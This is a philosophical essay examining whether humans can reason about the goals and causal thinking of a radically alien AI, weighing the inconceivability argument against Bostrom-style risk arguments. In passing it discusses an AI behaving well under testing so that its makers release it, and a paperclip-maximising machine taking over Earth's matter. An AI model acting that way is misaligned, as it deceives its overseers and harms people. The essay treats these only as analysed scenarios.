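# Whether Humans Can Reason About the Goals and Causal Thinking of a Radically Non-Human Intelligence

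## The argument and what it is aimed at

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe future systems as having goals, working out which actions cause which results, and competing for scarce resources. People developed these terms to talk about one another, and several writers have asked whether they would still fit a mind very unlike a human one. According to the inconceivability argument, human concepts may not apply to such a mind, so human conclusions about how it would act, including whether it would be dangerous or safe, are unreliable.

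The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment", meaning a working system that holds information about its surroundings. Intelligence is harder to define. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because that definition mentions ends, anyone who doubts that all minds have goals will object that it assumes they do. A looser definition, such as the ability to solve a wide range of problems, probably faces the same objection, since a problem is normally a problem for someone who is trying to do something. A concept is an ability to class things together and reason about them as a class. Someone with the concept of sugar can tell it from salt, recognise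 it as a cube or a powder, and expect it to dissolve in tea.

### The argument in steps

The inconceivability argument runs as follows.

1. There may be intelligences that organise their thinking by concepts no human has.
2. Goal, cause and scarce resource are concepts that fit human life.
3. So humans have no warrant for applying them to such intelligences.
4. Arguments about advanced AI do apply them.
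5. So those arguments are unreliable for such intelligences.

"Warrant" here means good reason to believe. The argument claims that humans could not know whether an alien mind had goals, not that it would lack them. This makes the argument harder to answer, because an opponent has to give a positive reason to think that the concepts apply to such a mind.

The writers who come closest to making the argument each state only part of it. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, asked in an interview for a 2013 book how anyone could reason or bargain with a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". The legal scholar John Danaher quotes the remark in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which examines how appeals to the limits of human understanding affect the debate over AI risk. Warwick's phrase could mean that a machine tracks more variables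 than a person can hold in mind, as weather models already do, or that it has a kind of thought no person could have. Only the second meaning would support the argument's first step.

An article in Skeptic magazine comes closer to the third step. Its author warns that future AI systems may have very different concepts from ours, and that terms like "goal" and "intuition" "may not even be particularly applicable" to how they think and act. Yet the author also argues that we should worry about AI, and that argument depends on such terms. The author defines intelligence partly as the ability to find good policies for achieving goals, and expects humans and machines to come into conflict because physical and computational resources are limited. The author hints that one can hold both positions by reasoning about what a capability would lead to and leaving aside how the machine achieves it.

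*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Shanahan takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture. On that view, an AI well beyond the human level should be more opaque than any lion. Shanahan means an AI that nobody could get just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He asks whether people can say anything intelligible about it that isn't distorted by their own values and concepts, and he answers with a qualified yes, for one kind of mind that he goes on to imagine. Of these three, only Warwick sounds convinced that understanding would fail, and he asks a rhetorical question without developing an argument.

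### The risk argument under attack

The main target is an argument that Bostrom has done the most to make explicit. Its first part is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not care about anything humans care about. The second is instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals favour the same means, including staying in operation, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of the standard example, in which a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips begins turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine endangers people without bearing them any ill will, because they are made of matter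 it can use and might interfere with its goal.

The argument uses all three disputed concepts. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Instrumental convergence is about means, and a means is something that would cause a goal to be achieved. The paperclip machine threatens people only because it could use the matter and energy they depend on.

Proponents of the risk argument already insist that AI would be strange. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect current training methods to yield "an alien mechanical mind" that looks for the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", as quoted in a Lawfare review. In this picture, the content of the machine's purposes is alien, but it still has purposes and looks for efficient ways to serve them. The inconceivability argument challenges the idea that the strangeness would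 be limited to that content.

This sets it apart from more familiar objections to the risk argument. *Is the Argument That AI Is an Xrisk Valid* argues that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, a general one when it predicts that AI will escape human control and a narrower, means-to-ends one in the orthogonality thesis. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, includes the objection that "goal-directedness" is vague, so the kind that economic pressure favours may not be the kind that makes a system dangerous. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares cite almost no empirical research showing that trained AIs have alien motives. A sharper definition or a good experiment could answer any of these objections. It is less clear that an experiment could answer the inconceivability argument, since researchers would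 have to report the result in the same words that the argument calls into question.

The objection also applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who thinks a machine would not want to dominate anyone, or would be content with modest computing power, is also attributing aims and needs to it.

### The space of possible minds

The usual support for the first step is the idea of "the space of possible minds". The phrase comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who in 1984 proposed a survey of that space. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in it the animal minds that exist on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, those that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

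Yudkowsky used the picture as a warning. In his version, as Yampolskiy reports it, a tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of a huge area is minds in general. All of these lie within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which reliably push the world toward some outcomes over others. This larger space includes natural selection, which is not a mind. Bostrom makes the same point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different only because people judge by the range of variation among humans. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side.

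Yudkowsky supports the warning by counting possible minds. Around two to the trillionth power mind designs would fit into a trillion bits. Each is a chance for a claim that "all minds do X" to be false and for a claim that "some mind does X" to be true. The first step of the inconceivability argument is a "some mind does X" claim, so the counting seems to favour it.

The size of the space of possible minds supports the idea of a radically non-human mind less than it seems to. At most, it guarantees a mind with any *coherent* property one cares to name, and whether "organised by concepts no human could have" is a coherent property is the point in dispute. Nor do minds need to differ deeply because there are many of them. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by repeatedly copying one and adding one to its favourite number, which produces minds that differ only in that number.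 The size of a region in this space is also weak evidence of which minds engineers will build, since an AI that learns from human writing is hardly a random draw.

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments bears more directly on the first step. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and since there is no upper limit on the number of states a mind can have, some minds have far more. He concludes that no human could ever fully understand those minds. That seems right, but it rules out only full understanding. Forecasters can tell which town a thunderstorm will reach without understanding the storm molecule by molecule. Yampolskiy himself also uses a much weaker standard, on which one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy.

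In the abstract of his talk *Can We Design a Mind*, Sloman (2002) defended the view that the space of possible designs, despite its variety, has an intelligible structure. He was opposing people who regard evolved minds as an unintelligible tangle of mechanisms that happen to work.

### Concepts a mind uses and concepts true of it

As far as anyone can tell, a bacterium has no concepts. It swims in short runs, turns in a random direction, and turns less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising. It is still true that bacteria move toward sugar, and knowing this lets us predict that they will drift to the other side of a dish if the sugar is moved there. We can use the concept of sugar to describe what a bacterium does even though the bacterium doesn't use that concept itself.

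People can often understand how a system behaves without imagining themselves in its place. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without a notion of warmth. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection builds complex machines without having emotions, and that biologists learned to describe it accurately only after a long fight to stop putting themselves in its place. His essay also suggests why people confuse understanding with this kind of imagining. Humans predict one another by imitating the other person's anger or beliefs in their own heads. This method fails for a mind that has nothing like anger or belief, but other methods can remain even when it feels as though none do. Biologists used experiments and mathematics to understand natural selection.

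An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how much depends on the difference. *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* treats a goal as an idea inside the agent, a sign that gets its meaning from the agent's other signs. One example is a program that has learned to fetch yellow cheese in a maze and heads for yellow objects instead when the cheese is white. The post concludes that a more intelligent agent would have a different goal because it would have a richer web of signs. One commenter replied that people worried about safety can adopt a fixed outside point of view and ask which goal best describes the behaviour from there. The commenter admitted that any behaviour is compatible with many goals (the program might "want" to win, or to be near yellow pixels), and that only assumptions about what agents are like can narrow them down.

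The third step of the inconceivability argument says that humans have no warrant for applying their concepts to an alien mind, which could mean either of these two ideas. It might mean that humans have no good reason to suppose such a mind *thinks with* the concepts of goal, cause and scarce resource. This is plausible and follows fairly naturally from the first two steps, but it doesn't establish the argument's conclusion, because most of the risk argument doesn't require the machine to think in those terms. Bostrom even allows for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires, and supposes that someone could still build it to pursue any given goal. He uses "goal" to describe the system from outside.

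The step might instead mean that humans have no good reason to suppose the descriptions are *true of* such a mind. The conclusion would then follow, but the step would have far too little support, because a concept that originated in human life can still apply outside it. For example, people learned to weigh things in order to trade grain and metal, but they can also correctly say that Jupiter has mass.

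Some concepts do stop applying outside familiar conditions, though. "Up" works well near the surface of a planet but refers to nothing in deep space, because it depends on a local pull of gravity. A defender of the argument could maintain that "goal" is limited in the same way. This is a serious possibility, but the defender would need to explain what "goal" depends on and how a mind could lack it. The defender could fairly reply that biologists have observed bacteria, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Any justification for applying "goal" to a superintelligence would then have to come from elsewhere, such as how people built the system or facts about the physical world in which any mind has to act.

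The distinction doesn't protect every claim about dangerous AI either, because some descriptions are true of a system only if it has certain thoughts. Bostrom also warns of an AI that behaves well under testing so that its makers will release it. An AI could do that only if it represented, in some form, its makers and what they would do next. The claim that a machine will use up the matter around it attributes far less to the machine, and an argument about which concepts the machine thinks with doesn't affect that claim.

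## Ways in which a mind can be inconceivable

People call a mind inconceivable for at least five reasons. They may be unable to imagine being it, predict what it will do next, recognize that its plan is good, learn the concepts it thinks with, or describe it at all. People can easily shift from claiming one of these failures to claiming another, usually from a fairly ordinary one to a much more drastic one. How much the inconceivability argument can prove depends on which failure its defenders mean.

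### Five failures

The best-known example of a mind that nobody can imagine from the inside is a bat's. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) chose bats because nearly everyone accepts that they have experiences, yet they navigate by sonar, which works unlike any human sense. Nagel argued that picturing oneself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects at dusk, shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

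Nagel thinks outsiders can still form a "schematic conception" of a bat's experience, in which sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. He sees no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works. He also admits in a note that people may be able to imagine more than he supposes. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks, and someone who knew what that was like might form a rough idea of the bat's much finer sonar. Even without knowing what it is like to be a bat, a zoologist can predict that a hungry one will go after a moth. Nagel doubted that the mere fact of having experiences implies anything about how an organism behaves. If he was right, someone who wants to know what a machine will do can mostly ignore what it is like to be one.

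People can fail to predict a mind's next act for different reasons. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player can't predict a stronger one move by move, but can be fairly sure of losing.

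Surprise is poor evidence that a mind is alien, since a mind doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Arbital describes an AI that is less competent than a person overall but searches among options that people find hard to handle, and suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. In a very simple domain, even a brilliant machine has little room to surprise people. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, as long as it can act only within the game.

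Someone who fails to predict a chess move can often see soon afterwards why it was strong. In other cases, even seeing the choice doesn't reveal why it works. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Its example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand bringing in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know, for instance, that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

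In the example, nobody has switched the air conditioner on or explained it. If somebody switched it on, the householder would feel the room getting cooler and easily understand what the machine was for. With enough lessons, the householder could probably learn the physics too. People can also sometimes predict how a plan will unfold without seeing why it works. Someone who has watched ten air conditioners being installed can predict how the eleventh installation will go.

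This kind of failure may also be very common. A companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, argues that nobody in the tenth century could have checked the best solutions that modern technology allows for most real-world problems. Yet people in the tenth century had goals, knew about causes and had limited resources, just as people do now.

A more serious barrier would be a concept that no human could learn, even from a patient teacher. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. Nagel thinks there could be such concepts, and he distinguishes them from concepts that people merely haven't come across yet. If the Black Death had killed everyone, nobody would have discovered the transfinite numbers, which measure different sizes of infinity, even though the human mind was capable of grasping them. Humans might never be able to grasp some other facts, however long the species lasted, because "our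 structure does not permit us to operate with concepts" of the right type.

Even then, description may still be possible. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who has no sight and so could never acquire the human concept of lightning, which depends on what lightning looks like. The Martian could still study lightning as a physical phenomenon. Presumably it could also notice that humans go indoors during lightning and predict that they will do so again. Engineers are sometimes in a similar position with an AI system, when they can find where it represents something but can't say what it represents.

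Fiction offers the nearest thing to a mind that nobody can describe at all. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, scientists study an ocean that covers a distant planet, and they have many descriptions of it but no theory. As Matthews (2023) recounts in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, they can't agree whether to call it a "sentient ocean" or a "gravity-controlling colloid". One passage raises the question of what would become of contact if no exchange of knowledge were possible. But the scientists do know that copies of people from their past have appeared aboard their station, and they suspect that the ocean made them by reading the scientists' memories. Lem eventually writes that the ocean "lived, thought and acted".

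In Jeff VanderMeer's *Annihilation*, a biologist meets a creature called the Crawler. She sees layers in the shape of an archway, then a huge slug, then a star, and she struggles to keep her eyes on it. She can still say that it is in front of her and changing fast.

The inconceivability argument succeeds only if there are goals and causes we cannot describe. Bats, chess computers and air conditioners don't show that there are any, because we can say that the bat is hunting the moth, that Deep Blue's moves lead to checkmate and that the engineer wants a cool room.

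### From conceivable to possible

Without a real example, defenders of the argument have to show that such a mind is at least possible, and the natural evidence is that people can conceive of it. Philosophers have long used this kind of evidence but disagree about how good it is. They are usually interested in metaphysical possibility, which is whether something could have been the case at all, even under different laws of nature. An object travelling at a billion metres per second may be possible in this sense, although that is more than three times the speed of light. So even a perfect argument from conceivability wouldn't show that such a mind could exist in this universe, let alone that a company could build it.

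In 2002 the philosopher David Chalmers drew two distinctions about conceivability. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone, which roughly means that they find no contradiction in it. It is *positively* conceivable if someone can imagine a coherent situation in which it is true. He also distinguished between whether a claim seems conceivable at first and whether it would seem conceivable after ideal reflection, when no better reasoning could overturn the verdict.

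Negative conceivability on first impression is very easy to achieve. Until someone settles a mathematical conjecture, people find no contradiction in it or in its denial, yet one of the two is impossible. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building his account of arithmetic on an assumption about sets that seemed coherent until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Chalmers thinks that ideal positive conceivability almost certainly guarantees possibility, provided one is careful with words like "water", whose reference depends on what the world turns out to contain. Real people never reach the ideal, but Chalmers regards a positive picture that has survived a lot of scrutiny as extremely good evidence of possibility.

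Stephen Yablo, whose 1993 account influenced Chalmers, thought that imagining a world takes a good deal of detail. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that, on his view, nobody imagines a world containing a perfect being just by thinking "there is a perfect being". They have to imagine a particular way for that to be true, including other facts about the being.

Peter van Inwagen adopted this requirement in 1998 and concluded that people can hardly ever meet it for possibilities remote from ordinary life. He accepted that we know a table could have stood two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, but denied that we know there could be transparent iron. Someone might imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up something like a sheet of glass. But as *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"*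 (2021) points out, this scene fits just as well with a prank or a fraud. To imagine transparent iron itself, one would need a condensed-matter physicist's level of detail. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes van Inwagen making the same complaint about philosophers who confidently call purple cows possible without having asked whether cow DNA could carry the instructions for a purple pigment.

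Van Inwagen also offered an explanation for this confidence. People who could judge the distance to nearby objects well were once just as confident about the distance to the sun and stars, and were badly wrong. He compared treating whatever isn't contradictory as possible to misreading a map that marks some uninhabitable islands but doesn't claim to mark them all. It would be foolish to conclude that people could live on every unmarked island.

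His critics think this goes too far. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that the argument relies on possible worlds (complete ways things could have been), and that it is far from obvious that there are any. They also reject the suggestion that human judgement is unreliable about remote possibilities because evolution shaped it only for everyday ones, since the same reasoning would discredit arithmetic with large prime numbers. Hartl (2016), in *Modal scepticism*, argues that conceivability is a reliable guide unless there is a specific reason to distrust it, and that justification comes in degrees. But Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri defend a weaker principle that supports the same advice about method, and Hartl's view allows some evidence to be very weak, as a picture with its crucial details missing seems to be.

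### An intelligence with no goals

The sentence "there could be an intelligence with no goals" comes close to contradicting itself if intelligence includes means-ends reasoning, as it does on Bostrom's definition. A defender can avoid this by defining intelligence differently, for example as having and using a great deal of accurate information. Nobody has found a contradiction in the sentence under that definition. The sentence is then negatively conceivable on first impression, which is all that defenders have shown.

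They might try to form a positive picture by imagining a vast, silent machine that answers every question correctly and wants nothing. As with the Nobel speech, the scene would look the same if the machine were trying to be accurate, or if it wanted something and didn't say so. To picture the absence of goals, someone would need to fill in how the machine chooses which of an enormous number of possible calculations to run next. If it favours calculations that are likely to lead to the answer, it begins to look as though it has an aim. If it chooses at random, it is hard to see why its answers are correct. It may work in some other way, but neither Warwick nor the Skeptic article describes one.

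The details are much easier to fill in for a familiar system. A weather model uses a great deal of information and, as far as anyone can tell, has no goals. If it counts as an intelligence, then the sentence is true, because whatever exists is possible, an inference van Inwagen accepts. But this doesn't help the inconceivability argument, which needs a mind that humans couldn't judge either to have goals or to lack them. Meteorologists can easily apply the concept of a goal to a weather model and conclude that it has none.

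Even if a goalless intelligence seems obviously possible, the rival claim that having goals could be part of the nature of intelligence doesn't seem contradictory either. Philosophers usually hold that a thing's nature doesn't vary from one possible situation to another. On that view, if goals could be part of the nature of intelligence, they are, and every possible intelligence has them, so the two claims can't both be true. According to the *Precis*, van Inwagen thought that arguments from remote possibilities always end in stalemates like this. For example, "I could exist without anything material" and "I could exist without anything immaterial" lead to opposite conclusions about whether a person is a material thing.

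Even if nobody can picture a goalless intelligence, that is weak evidence that there can't be one. Cutter's *The Inconceivability Argument*, which is about consciousness, defends a similar principle, that a claim is probably false if even an ideal thinker couldn't positively conceive it. But what humans fail to picture is a poor guide to what an ideal thinker would fail to picture. Chalmers gives the example of creatures whose colour experience has twelve dimensions. People can't picture such experience, probably because they lack concepts that other creatures might have.

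### Talking about what nobody can conceive

Someone who calls a mind inconceivable is still claiming that it is a mind, and usually also that it is intelligent and thinks with concepts. But "mind", "intelligent" and "concept" are themselves human concepts. If no human concept fits the thing, these don't either, and there is no reason to call it a mind.

One reply is that people can refer to a thing without having the concepts that would explain it. They talked about lightning for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of electric charge. Before any astronomer had identified Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier could think of it as whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 he used those disturbances to work out where to look for it. In Nagel's example, someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later.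 This person has good reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be so.

The reply shows that humans could talk about a mind far beyond their understanding. Nagel's example of Martians trying to understand humans supports this. The Martians might be unable to form any idea of what it is like to be human, but they would be wrong to conclude that it isn't like anything in particular.

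In all these cases, though, people identify the thing using ordinary concepts that fit it. Le Verrier identified Neptune by what it caused. A defender who refers to an alien mind as "whatever is sending these signals" has applied the concept of cause to it, one of the concepts the argument was supposed to put in doubt. Lem's scientists can point at their ocean, but we can refer to a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet only by describing it, and some of the description has to be true.

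The defender can retreat to the view that some human concepts fit the alien mind and others don't. "Intelligence" might fit, for example, while "goal" does not. This view is coherent and much more modest, but the defender then needs a reason to doubt that "goal" in particular fits.

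## Whether there are concepts no human could grasp

A rat can learn to find food in a maze by always turning left. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, no amount of training will teach it to turn right at every prime-numbered fork (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). The rat can recognize a fork, but it has no concept of a prime number and apparently no way to acquire one. Several philosophers think humans similarly lack the concepts needed to understand some part of the world, and cannot acquire them. If they are right, an AI might think with concepts that people could never learn, as the first step of the inconceivability argument supposes.

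### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property. A mind can be closed to a theory in the same sense. Presumably monkeys can't grasp the property of being an electron, and armadillos can't grasp elementary arithmetic. McGinn thinks minds are biological products that differ between species as bodies do, so he sees no reason to expect the human mind to be able to grasp everything. A property can be real even if some creature can't form a concept of it, just as ultraviolet light is real although people can't see it.

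In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) say that closure requires an obstacle that lies in the mind and holds in principle. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because it results from where we are, and any other creature here would share it. Theories that people fail to find for lack of time or money don't count either, nor do truths that are merely very hard to reach.

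In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor had reached a similar view, which he called epistemic boundedness, by a more general argument. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis explain in *The end of science?* (2020), he argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument would also apply to a superintelligence, which would be unable to grasp some concepts, and some of those might be concepts that people have.

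McGinn also distinguishes problems that only some minds can solve from problems that no possible mind could solve. The inconceivability argument requires concepts that a machine could grasp but humans could not, since no AI could have a concept that no possible mind could have.

McGinn's own example of closure is how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Looking at a brain shows them tissue arranged in space, and McGinn thinks that scientists trying to explain what they see there will only ever postulate more things of the same sort. He concludes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that humans can't form a concept of it. More intelligence wouldn't help as long as people still built their concepts from perception and introspection.

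Fodor was less sure. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his 1991 review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, he described this kind of pessimism as a conclusion drawn from a long run of failures. He pointed out that some problems that seemed hopeless turned out not to be once somebody had a good idea.

### Wolpert's arguments from evolution

David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, makes a broader case that doesn't depend on consciousness. He is interested in what people can't conceive, as opposed to what they can conceive but can't know. For example, nobody will ever find out how many cells there were in a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago, but everybody understands the question.

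Wolpert first argues that thinking takes a lot of energy. Weight for weight, the brain uses far more than almost any other organ except the heart and liver. Natural selection should therefore have given humans about as much intelligence as they needed to live as social omnivores in African forest and savanna. He sees a sign of this limit in the fact that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. If fully understanding physical reality takes some mental ability that was no use on the savanna and didn't come as a side effect of a useful one, humans won't have it.

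But Wolpert doesn't show that there is any such ability, and similar reasoning would have ruled out much that people have since achieved. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that no human has travelled near the speed of light or lived close to a very massive object, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet engineers now rely on the theory of curved space-time to make satellite navigation work.

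Wolpert suggests that tools such as writing helped people develop better technology, which in turn gave them better tools. But he thinks this feedback may only have enlarged abilities people already had. If so, whole kinds of science could remain out of reach however much those abilities grew.

His next argument is statistical. Take every other species that has ever lived and ask whether it lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully. Each of them does, Wolpert thinks, since none of their members could follow all of human science. He then appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating how likely an unbroken run is to continue. Suppose that an unknown proportion *p* of species are deficient in this way, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone looked. If all *n* species examined so far are deficient, the chance that the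 next one is deficient too is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After one species, the chance that humans are deficient is two thirds, and after ten it is eleven twelfths. Wolpert speaks of billions of species. With just one billion, the chance that humans are *not* deficient is about one in a billion.

Wolpert himself calls the argument crude, and adding more species wouldn't repair it. The rule suits a species picked at random, but humans are under discussion because they are the only species known to do science. The same rule would wrongly imply that humans almost certainly can't do long division, because no other species can.

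The table is also very weak evidence about humans, because humans did the scoring with human science. An animal counts as deficient if it can't grasp something that humans can. That is a fair way to score animals, but any species able to draw up such a table would probably find all the others deficient. If humans could understand everything, they would have recorded exactly the same results, and the formula would still have given them a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to do so.

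Wolpert considers whether another species might have a science that people have failed to notice. He answers that humans have transformed the planet, and other species would have done the same if they had known enough. He then wonders whether some whales might know a great deal but lack the hands to build anything. If that is a real possibility, some of the scores are uncertain too.

Wolpert also argues from the history of life. The range of kinds of mental ability found on Earth, such as sensing, remembering and planning, seems to have grown over time, apart from mass extinctions. If the trend continues, future organisms will have kinds of ability that no living species has. That seems likely enough, but humans can lack an ability, such as a bat's sonar, and still form a concept of it. The trend would support closure only if humans couldn't form a concept of some of the new abilities.

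Wolpert raises a more troubling possibility by comparing humans to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions and doesn't even know what a question is. He asks whether understanding the world might take something equally basic that humans can't imagine. All human mathematics, he points out, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, just as human language does. He finds this suspicious, as if ants had concluded that pheromone trails were enough to describe the universe. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they use finite ones to do it, so Wolpert thinks they can only refer to such structures, not grasp them.

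Pointing can be enough for correct reasoning, though, and mathematicians have proved a great deal about infinite objects that nobody could write out in full. Wolpert's essay is also a finite string of symbols, and he admits that, if he is right, some truth beyond the reach of such strings might overturn his argument. He replies that people live with this sort of worry all the time. Mathematicians go on trusting their theorems even though Kurt Gödel showed that they can't prove their main systems free of contradiction from within those systems. Physicists likewise disregard the minute chance, allowed by quantum mechanics, that a lion will materialise on the sofa.

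That is a reasonable defence, but someone who describes an AI as having goals can use it too. The mere possibility that something inconceivable would overturn a conclusion isn't a good reason to abandon the conclusion.

### Understanding the question but not the answer

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the comparison between humans and other animals. A monkey can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Consciousness baffles humans because they do understand the questions about it. Dennett wants McGinn to produce a creature that can definitely understand some question but definitely can't understand the answer. He also notes that Chomsky and Fodor credit people with being able to understand infinitely many sentences, and asks why these wouldn't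 include the sentences that best express the answer.

McGinn had already described an imaginary creature of this kind in 1989. It has the mind that David Hume thought humans have, in which every idea is copied from something the senses supplied. It might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could never form the idea of a molecule. The example shows that a creature can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. McGinn adds that human children are often in this position for a while, but his example doesn't show that any real creature is in it permanently.

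Dennett's reply is less effective against Wolpert. If humans lacked something as basic as the idea of a question, they wouldn't be baffled, because they wouldn't notice that anything was missing. Unlike Dennett's monkey, however, people can already ask whether a machine has goals. They may still be unable to understand the answer, just as McGinn's imaginary creature can't understand why ice melts.

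### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Dennett, arguing in his 2011 book The Beginning of Infinity that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper did before. If people lack something that more speed and memory could not make up for, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

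The point about speed and memory draws on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with enough time and memory, can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the machine's instructions one at a time. So a person could, in principle, execute any program an AI runs.

A person can execute a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers does roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications to produce one word. Someone who did one of these every second without stopping would need more than six thousand years to produce that word, and would then have no better idea of why the model produced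 it. Wolpert mentions calculations so long that no computer could finish them before the universe runs down.

Perhaps the understanding belongs to the person and the paper together, but anyone who had to decide whether to trust the machine would still lack it.

Besides his argument from execution, Deutsch thinks that people create explanations, and that in a single jump humans gained the ability to explain everything. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected by citing a national survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults fell into the lowest band of literacy. Adults in this band couldn't do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence, and it is hard to believe that all of them could explain quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch could blame poor schooling, illness or lack of interest, and would often be right, but this makes it very difficult to test the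 claim that anybody could explain anything given the right upbringing.

Deutsch also moves too quickly from "no human could explain it" to "it has no explanation". McGinn holds that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that humans happen to be unable to reach. Fodor's review challenges this view in a way that supports Deutsch. Fodor wrote that our only notion of explanation is of explanation for us, so he asked how having no explanation differs from having one that only God can understand. An AI could show a difference. If it used a theory that nobody could follow to design new materials, and the materials always behaved as it had predicted, people would have good reason to think that there was an explanation and that the AI had it.

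### Tools and groups

Boudry and colleagues object that believers in closure consider only a single, unaided brain, though they don't claim that humans can explain everything. Climate scientists routinely use computers and mathematics to model the climate, which none of them could do in their head. Physicists collectively understand how the Higgs boson was found, though probably no single physicist understands every detail. Other animals may be like adding machines, with fixed limits, while humans with language and mathematics are more like general-purpose computers. To establish that a problem is closed, someone would have to show that no combination of people and tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, could make progress on it.

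Vlerick and Boudry also separate having a correct theory from finding it intelligible. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has sixteen corners, even if none can picture one. Quantum mechanics yields extremely accurate predictions, although the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooks this distinction. He shows at most that people find the link between brain and mind bewildering, which doesn't mean they can't discover the true theory of it. People can also find a false theory intelligible, as they did for centuries with Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the Earth.

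People can start by following a procedure and later gain some understanding of it. Physics students have to trust the mathematics of quantum mechanics and work through it carefully even for trivial results. Experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it, and can sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. They develop this intuition partly through analogies, for example with ordinary waves. Understanding would be less likely to develop if the procedure took six thousand years of arithmetic. If human understanding does have limits, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become gradually harder rather than stop abruptly.

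This is a good answer to McGinn's claim that humans will *never* understand consciousness, but a weaker one to the inconceivability argument, which requires only that humans *may* be unable to grasp some concepts. Boudry and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

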